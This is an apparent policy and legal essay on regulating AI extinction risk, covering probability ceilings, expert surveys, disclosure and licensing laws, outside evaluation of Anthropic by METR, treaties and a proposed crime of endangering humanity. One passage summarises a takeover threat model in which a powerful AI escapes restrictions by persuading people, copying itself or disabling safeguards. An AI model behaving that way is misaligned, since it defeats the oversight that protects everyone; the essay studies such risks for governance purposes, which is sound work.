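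Developers can reduce the problem by giving several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety report did something similar. It argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any which did not would probably keep an electric charge. It also argued that if neutral, stable black holes could quickly swallow the Earth, collisions in space would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For AI, however, two tests of the same model may fail for the same reason, and developers have no natural evidence comparable to the surviving stars.

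One objection is that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg could themselves be wrong. They accept this, but even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken should raise a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in ten million. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

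Developers can make honest mistakes, but a ceiling also gives them a reason to produce a low estimate, and uncertainty about the risk makes that easy. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers claimed a failure risk of one in 100,000 per launch. Its engineers thought it was about one in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer.

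Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an estimate into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, including some from outside the company. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance that a group acquires a pathogen and another the chance that it releases one successfully. This makes it harder for any single assessor to push the total towards a convenient answer. But if five assessors each halve their figure to please the company, the combined estimate is still too low by a factor of 32.

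### Only survivors look back

The Large Hadron Collider first collided particles in 2009. Humanity's survival since then does not confirm that the collider is safe, because nobody would be left to notice if it had destroyed the Earth. Anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was.

The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom applied this point to colliders in 2005. Similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years, and earlier safety arguments had relied partly on the Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom observed that even if such collisions often destroyed planets, every living observer would be on a planet that had survived. To correct for this bias, they used the date when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected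 estimate put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. By then, the New York collider had been running for five years, and its safety report had not accounted for the bias.

Philosophers disagree about how much this effect weakens survival as evidence of safety. Some argue that a gambler who survives 20 rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, because survival was much more likely if it was, even though a dead gambler could not have drawn any conclusion. Critics answer that the gambler could have learned about the gun in other ways, while humanity only ever observes histories in which it survived.

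Even if survival counts as evidence, it is weak evidence about small risks. Suppose developers release 1,000 AI systems and humanity survives. The probability of surviving all of them was about 90% if each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and about 37% if each had a one in 1,000 chance. A regulator who had thought these two risk levels equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about five to two, even though the higher is ten times as large.

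Regulators can count the disasters that people survive, compare the number with what the developers predicted, and reject a method that predicted too few. This tests the method's estimate of extinction risk only if smaller failures occur and resemble the one that would kill everyone.

### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

Physicists could assess the risk from colliders using well-tested theories and evidence from billions of years of natural collisions. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that science may have no comparable way to assess whether a powerful AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true.

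The argument for the hypothesis has four steps. People cannot specify exactly what they value. An AI system with an imperfect goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. Humans depend on those surroundings and die if the system takes apart enough of them. Finally, a sufficiently powerful system can get around any restriction, for example by persuading people to help it, copying itself, or disabling its safeguards.

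A theoretical model can test this argument only if it includes the features the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which a model with a fixed Moon cannot settle. Similarly, a model of AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of defining harm. A useful model must let the system dismantle almost anything and must include human extinction as a possible outcome. It must also allow at least one way around the restrictions, such as other agents the system can influence, the ability to copy itself, or restrictions that are part of the modeled world and that the system can therefore interfere with.

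Experts must also be able to solve the model, which means finding the system's best strategy and proving that it is close to optimal. They can do this for simple games, which leave out most of the features above, but nobody can do it for the real world, which has all of them. Researchers could experiment instead, but a decisive experiment requires building a powerful AI system, which creates the risk they want to measure. Existing scientific methods might therefore fail to detect a real danger.

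Estimates may still be useful. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice, so it could be true even if no real system is dangerous. Researchers may also be able to divide the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. But a court deciding whether a particular system exceeds the ceiling of one in 80,000 needs an answer now, and neither theory nor experiment can yet provide one.

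### How far experts disagree

Without a reliable calculation, regulators would have to rely on expert judgement. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%.

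When the researchers asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the narrower question should have produced a lower median.

A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged.

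Prominent individuals disagree much more. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, has put the probability below 0.01%. Hinton said in December 2024 that it was 10% to 20% within 30 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%. These estimates do not all refer to the same outcome or period, and both surveys predate the rapid progress of 2026.

Whether a forecast exceeds the ceiling again depends on the unit the ceiling applies to. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 300 times the illustration's ceiling of one in 80,000, but it covers all AI until 2100. Divided evenly among 1,000 systems, it is about one in 260,000 each, so every system complies. The surveyed researchers' 5%, which also covers disempowerment, averages about one in 20,000 per system, so the average system breaks the law.

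With so much disagreement, the outcome of a case would depend mainly on which side had the burden of proof. The ceiling would amount to a ban if developers had to show that their systems were below it, since none could, but it would restrain nobody if prosecutors had to show that a system was above it, since they would fail. Price argues that the burden should fall on people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Criminal courts also weigh the harm of each error, but they put the burden on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A criminal penalty for exceeding the ceiling would therefore be especially hard to impose.

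### Ceilings in use

Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. In Britain, a plant's risk of killing a given member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. It also uses a supporting target of no more than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years.

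Regulators can check these figures against experience, unlike a ceiling on the probability of extinction. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American target, although most of those reactors were outside American control.

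Even so, the commission uses the American goals mainly to decide which safety rules to write, and then enforces the rules rather than the goals themselves. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push a model above that level. Those abilities would serve as capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards or a halt. Inspectors would test for abilities, which they can observe, and would not have to measure the probability of disaster each time.

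Suppose a regulator accepts a one in 10,000 chance a year that a model helps somebody release a deadly pathogen. If ten groups attempt it each year, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than one in 100,000. Biologists could then try to identify the abilities that would help that much. But the regulator has to guess the number of groups, and if there are 100, the permitted increase is ten times smaller. Because of such uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions for now, but not determine them.

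Standards in other industries vary too widely to be much help in choosing the ceiling. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

AI companies have mostly avoided choosing a ceiling. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. None of the companies defined acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but gave no probability at which it would stop. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or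 $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but set no threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for accepting the risk that its models pursue the wrong goals.

These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice. They also predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped G42 write its policy, which ranked third of the 12.

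Two reviews from 2026 suggest that reluctance is only part of the reason for the gap. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, although experts do not agree on what those are. Risk models also become hard to check as they grow. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45, yet most current models assume that every quantity is independent. Ziosi and colleagues add that researchers have no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to a field with so much uncertainty. The European code also requires developers to leave a safety margin below their own thresholds, but many company policies do not include one.

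The law can make companies less willing to name a figure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and assess their models for catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no maximum probability, but a company that violates its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million. If a company had promised to keep the risk of extinction below one in 100,000, a prosecutor could call experts to testify that it had broken the promise, but would struggle more to prove a violation if the company had promised only to keep risk at "acceptable" levels.

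## Duties that bind before anything has gone wrong

A prosecutor who could never prove that a project's risk was above one in 80,000 might easily prove that the company never filed a risk assessment. A legislature can therefore leave the probability out of the offence and require developers to do things that people can observe: assess a system, report on it, get permission to build it, admit inspectors, or halt when told to. A company can break any of these duties before a catastrophe happens, while courts still function.

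### The four steps, moved forward

Suppose a law forbids large training runs unless a regulator has approved a safety assessment, and a company starts one without approval. The regulator can detect the violation by comparing its list of approvals with the data centres drawing enough power for such a run. It can easily identify the company because the data centre's owner knows who rented the chips. The company still has managers and a bank account, so a court can sanction it. The regulator can also reverse the violation by making the company stop the run and delete the half-trained model.

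Some duties are easier to enforce than others. A regulator knows at once when a quarterly report does not arrive. Inspectors also know when a company turns them away, which is a breach regardless of what they would have found inside. A duty to report accidents is harder to enforce, because a regulator who has not heard about an accident does not know that a report is missing. To catch a false assessment, officials need their own source of information.

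A company can delete a model from its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), strangers may already have copied them. A duty that applies before training or release therefore leaves more that can still be undone than one that applies afterwards.

None of these duties matches the danger exactly. A company could file every form and still build something lethal, or forget one and harm nobody. Lawmakers already accept this mismatch elsewhere. For example, driving without a licence is an offence even for an excellent driver.

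### Disclosure and permission

A duty to disclose requires a company to tell the government or the public what it is doing and how dangerous it thinks this is. California's SB 53 is mainly a law of this kind. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, followed the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group convened by the governor, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Disclosure gives officials some of the knowledge that, according to Shavell, they need before they can sensibly intervene early. But a company that truthfully reports a grave danger has met this duty and may carry on unless another rule stops it.

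Under a licensing system, the operator of a nuclear plant or the maker of a new drug must get a regulator's approval before starting. Miotti proposes the same for AI models that are large but below his absolute cap on computing power. Developers would have to present positive evidence that a model keeps the risk of extinction acceptably low. The company safety policies he examined in 2023 did not require such evidence, and they let a company abandon its limits if it decided that a competitor was being reckless.

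The two approaches differ most when nobody knows whether a project is safe. Suppose a regulator can show that five of ten projects are safe and two are dangerous, but cannot judge the other three. Under a pure disclosure law, all ten go ahead. If the regulator can stop a project by proving danger, eight go ahead. If developers have to prove safety, only five do.

For advanced AI, the projects that nobody can judge may be the largest group. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and most existing AI standards were written when systems were much narrower. A licensing body would have to decide what counts as proof without an agreed test. It might approve anyone who submitted enough paperwork, or refuse everyone, as with a ceiling on probability.

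Even so, a licensing requirement makes a violation much easier to prove. The prosecutor has to show that the company trained the model without permission, not that the model was dangerous.

### A duty that begins early and is broken late

A duty that binds people early enough to prevent harm can still be useless if the law counts it as broken only once the harm has begun. In *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide binds states before genocide begins but is broken only once it has begun.

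In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The 1948 Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide as well as to punish it, and Bosnia sued Serbia under it. The International Court of Justice held that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, and its leaders should have known there was a serious risk of genocide, yet they did nothing to stop the killing.

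The judges held that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place, and only when the killing begins. No court can hold a government responsible for ignoring the risk if no genocide follows. The court took this position even though it described the duty as one of conduct, which meant that Serbia had to use whatever means were reasonably available but did not have to succeed.

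The duty to prevent genocide can be enforced after a genocide because the crime destroys a group but leaves other states and courts in place. The International Court of Justice could rule on Serbia's conduct 12 years after the Srebrenica massacre. Bosnia still received only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law. The court refused compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre.

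Suppose that a treaty obliges states to prevent human extinction, and that judges read it in the same way. A government learns that a laboratory on its territory is about to run an experiment with a serious risk of killing everyone. The duty to prevent this arises that day, and the government ignores it. The government breaches the treaty only if the experiment kills everyone, and then no court is left to hear the case. It could lose a case only if the extinction were slow enough for survivors to go to court after the killing had started. If humanity were permanently disempowered instead, the judges would still be alive, but nobody would carry out their ruling.

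The treaty could avoid this problem by stating that a government breaks its duty when it fails to act on a serious risk, whether or not the harm follows. The same court has enforced a duty of this kind. Costa Rica built a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the effects on the river beside it. In 2015, the judges held that Costa Rica had broken international law by skipping the assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm.

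### The statutes in December 2026

Legislatures have so far preferred disclosure to licences. The table gives the main rules for the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | Trigger | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models against theft | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
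| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and follow it, report on risks from internal use, report critical incidents within 15 days | 10²⁶ training operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar to California's | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

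The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. A company can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, commits it to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. This is the closest equivalent in the table to a duty to halt, but it is weaker than a licence because developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

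The European rules mainly concern models that a company puts on the EU market, while California's also cover models used only internally. That matters because developers use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and never sell some of them.

SB 53 binds each company to a policy that the company writes itself. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its published policy required for systems with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on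 their own for long periods. A court would have to decide what the policy meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had violated it.

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework, and it published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with California's law. Three new versions of the voluntary policy took effect in ten weeks between April and July 2026, though Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision so readers can see where a commitment has weakened.

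Both state laws are milder than some of their supporters wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and cut the fines by 90%. The effect of such laws will depend largely on how officials apply them, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, expects California's choices to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

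Congress has passed no comparable law. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the duties California imposes remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

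Neither the Commission nor California appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules so far. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months and New York's law is not yet in force, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about how strict the enforcers will be.

### Fines and revenue

An act-based sanction deters a company only if it costs more than the company gains by breaking the rule. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million. That is about $184 million a day, so every eight minutes the company takes in as much as California's maximum fine for a single violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion.

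Suppose that finishing a safety assessment would delay a new model by a week and cost Anthropic a tenth of that week's revenue, or about $129 million. To deter the company from skipping the assessment, a fine would have to exceed $129 million if the authorities caught every violator, or $516 million if they caught one in four. The American fines are far below both figures, unless a court counts hundreds of separate violations.

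The European limit looks more serious, but the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. If the whole of 2025 had been like its third quarter, turnover would have been about $5.5 billion and the largest possible fine, at 3 per cent, about $166 million. That would deter the company if detection was certain, but not if the chance of detection was one in four. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be almost $1 billion, which would be enough in both cases.

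A violation can hurt a company more than the fine does. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so it needs the confidence of investors and customers for years. A public finding that it had hidden a danger could damage that confidence far more than a $1 million fine would. The same commitments make every week of delay more expensive, which increases the temptation to skip the assessment.

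### What an outside evaluator could detect

Even a large fine is useless if nobody can tell that a report is wrong. The best evidence on this comes from METR, an evaluator that Anthropic invited in to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, but could refuse any single request. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was unsure of the size of the change, and would not have been surprised by either 1.3 times or three times the old pace.

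Outsiders could not easily have reached this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The internal models' scores made that argument much harder to defend. An inspector who sees only released models will therefore tend to notice a change of pace late.

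METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version. The published report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's numbers and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The difference mattered because a doubling of the pace was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

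METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The review agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models at that time were low.

A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company broke the law by describing an estimate of 1.97 as less than two. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this description is literally true, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A statement about the speed of research may not even count as one about catastrophic risk. A rule requiring companies to publish their central estimate and its range would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could compare the published numbers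 with the internal ones.

The public, however, cannot check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the findings harder to verify. METR had won the right to reveal where the redactions were and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but it thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

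Anthropic's reason serves its commercial interest, but it is also serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. Nuclear inspectors handle a similar problem by examining secret material and reporting to a body that keeps it secret. An AI regulator could do the same if the law gave it access. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally oblige the company to cooperate instead of relying on its consent.

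Needing Anthropic's consent has not stopped METR from criticizing the company. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a flawed staff survey. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing. But a company with more to hide could simply not invite outside reviewers.

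Anthropic's policy applies the threshold if the company observes or expects a doubling of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened once and wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had argued four days earlier that METR's findings already showed the threshold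 had been crossed.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The statement appeared in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so financial law may have done more than any AI law to prompt the disclosure.

Counting expected progress lets a rule take effect sooner, since benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. Almost four months passed between 15 July and the announcement, and at double speed that is nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and a less candid company could avoid such a threshold by not admitting that it expects to reach it. Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, either. The policy calls for closer recording of AI development, more security research and regular tests of whether models have the intended aims.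 Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Employees as witnesses

People who work at a company may notice a false report long before an inspector does. Whether they speak up depends on what they think will happen to them.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem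 was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and if employees were allowed to pass anything to anyone in the name of safety, even a dangerous model would be hard to protect from theft. But if staff believe they may lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator, evaluators will learn less, whatever OpenAI intended.

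California's law addresses part of this problem. It forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company about what they reasonably believe is a substantial danger or a violation of the law. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add approved evaluators and require them to keep what they learn confidential.

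### Inspection between states

A national law binds only the companies within that nation's reach, so some researchers have drafted treaties that would set the same limits everywhere. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same cap Miotti proposes, and would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

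The low limit of 16 chips gives inspectors time. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need almost five years to reach the cap on total operations. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would need 18 days. Such a cluster draws roughly two megawatts, no more than many factories, so inspectors could not rely on electricity use to find it and would have to track chips from the factories that make them.

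Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed something much looser. On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A state that promised to disclose incidents or allow checks, and then did not, could be in breach while there was still time to respond. But a promise that humans will always remain in control has the same defect as the duty in *Bosnia v Serbia* if states break it only when control is lost. The proposal has no agreed text, so its drafters can still avoid this defect.

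A state that has joined a treaty requiring inspections violates it by refusing them, even if it has nothing to hide. If a state never joined, other governments can put pressure on it to admit inspectors, but they have no breach to punish.

North Korea shows how little may follow when a breach is detected. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but in 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from its plants did not match what it had declared. In February 1993, the agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. By April, the agency's board had found it in violation of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency had detected and attributed the breach within months, without having to find a bomb. The Council called on North Korea to comply, and years of negotiation followed. North Korea left the treaty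 in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has its weapons.

The Council could not do even this much against the leading AI powers. The United States and China are permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves. Other states would have to act on their own, and cutting off chips is probably their best tool. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the factories there depend on Dutch machines. A cutoff would slow a state that was still buying chips, but for years it would do little against one that already had a large stock. Sabotage and air strikes would be quicker, but bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that a ban on extinction is meant to prevent.

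States usually respond to a broken treaty by ceasing to obey it themselves. The United States left its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. This works well enough for tariffs, because the violator loses the benefit it bargained for. If one state exceeds a cap on AI training and its rival does the same in response, this punishes the violator but leaves the world with two dangerous projects instead of one.

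A refusal at least gives other governments a clear date from which to act. After its refusal, North Korea took more than 13 years to build a bomb, but a state that had stockpiled enough chips might need only months to train a forbidden model.

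## Punishing people for the risk they took

A company could hold every licence, file every report and still risk everyone's lives. While courts exist, they can also penalise it for taking that risk. Criminal law can do this through an endangerment offence, which punishes creating a danger whether or not harm follows. After a small accident, civil law can make the company pay for the much larger disaster that could have happened instead.

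### The proposed crime of postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a new international crime called postericide. A person would commit it by acting, on purpose or recklessly, in a way "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

The number of people alive is a poor guide to how close humanity is to extinction. A few thousand people could be safe if technology reliably helped them to have healthy children, while eight billion could be a day from extinction if a particle collider was about to create a black hole. McKinnon therefore looks for an "extinction mechanism", a process that would quickly kill most or all of humanity if it continued. The forbidden conduct is starting such a process or making an existing one worse.

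McKinnon gives two examples from climate change. In one, an American president who denies climate science leaves the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil-fuel company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise sharply. McKinnon doesn't say who would be guilty in either case, but she says that ordinary people whose daily lives produce greenhouse gases do nothing wrong. The likely defendants are therefore people who run states or multinational companies. International courts try individuals, so prosecutors would have to show how each defendant was responsible for what the state or company did.

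### What a prosecutor would have to prove

McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. Prosecutors need only show that a driver's blood contained more alcohol than the law allows, not that the driver nearly hit somebody. Legislators set that limit because drivers above it cause many more deaths. Similarly, a court could convict someone of postericide because the conduct was of a dangerous type, without finding that this particular act had brought extinction closer.

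The comparison works less well when legislators have to define the type. They could set the alcohol limit by studying thousands of crashes, and a breath test quickly shows whether a driver is over it. They have no record of human extinctions to study. Under Shue's rule, which McKinnon adopts, prosecutors would not need an exact probability, but they would need to show a well-understood mechanism, which is easier for an engineered pathogen than for an AI system that might escape control. A legislature could define the type by something measurable, such as training a very large model without permission. That would make the offence easy to prove, but it would be a licensing rule with a heavier penalty.

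The prosecutor would also have to prove the defendant's state of mind. McKinnon follows the legal philosopher Antony Duff in distinguishing attacking people from endangering them. Someone who means to create the danger attacks the victims, while a reckless person endangers them by going ahead despite knowing that the danger is unacceptable.

Recklessness is the important part for AI, since hardly any developer wants to kill everyone. It would cover an executive who releases a new system for profit while believing it has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but not one who sincerely and foolishly believes the chance is zero. The executives who had warned the public most openly would therefore be the easiest to convict, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to stop estimating the risk. A negligence standard would remove the advantage of not knowing the risk, because it depends on what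 a reasonable person would have known. But criminal law usually reserves its longest sentences for people who knew what they were doing.

### Why the crime rests on security

The obvious reason to punish people for endangering humanity is that extinction would be terrible, but McKinnon avoids relying on this because philosophers disagree about why. Derek Parfit thought that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99%, partly because it would end all future progress in knowledge and ethics. Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if they knew that humanity would end soon after their deaths. McKinnon accepts that these accounts may be true, but doubts that the ideals behind international criminal law include protecting progress or a sense of purpose.

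International criminal law does protect people from violence and the loss of their basic rights. She therefore bases the crime on human security, dependable access to what people need for a decent life, including food, health and physical safety. A person who is safe today but cannot expect to be safe next year is not secure. An extinction mechanism damages the security of everyone alive and of anyone born while it operates, so the crime has victims even if a court refuses to consider people who will never be born.

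This basis for punishment fits slow catastrophes better than instant ones. If a collider destroyed the Earth without warning, nobody would have gone hungry or lived in fear beforehand. To punish anyone for that risk, a court would have to accept that people can be insecure without knowing it, like the residents of a house with an undetected gas leak.

The same reasoning might support a law against endangering people's control over their own future. McKinnon observes that a tyrannical world government could also damage human security worldwide and for generations. Postericide would not cover someone who risked permanently disempowering people but left everyone alive, so legislators would need a separate offence that defines the danger differently.

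Under some theories of international law, postericide would not count as an international crime. Larry May argues that international crimes harm humanity by targeting people as members of a smaller group, such as a religion, whereas an extinction mechanism threatens everyone alike. McKinnon rejects that requirement and prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that international courts may intervene when a state commits or permits widespread violations of basic rights.

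### Is there a precedent?

McKinnon writes that international criminal law has no crime of endangerment like postericide and that all its offences require intention. But many countries' national laws punish drunk driving and the sale of hazardous products before anyone is harmed.

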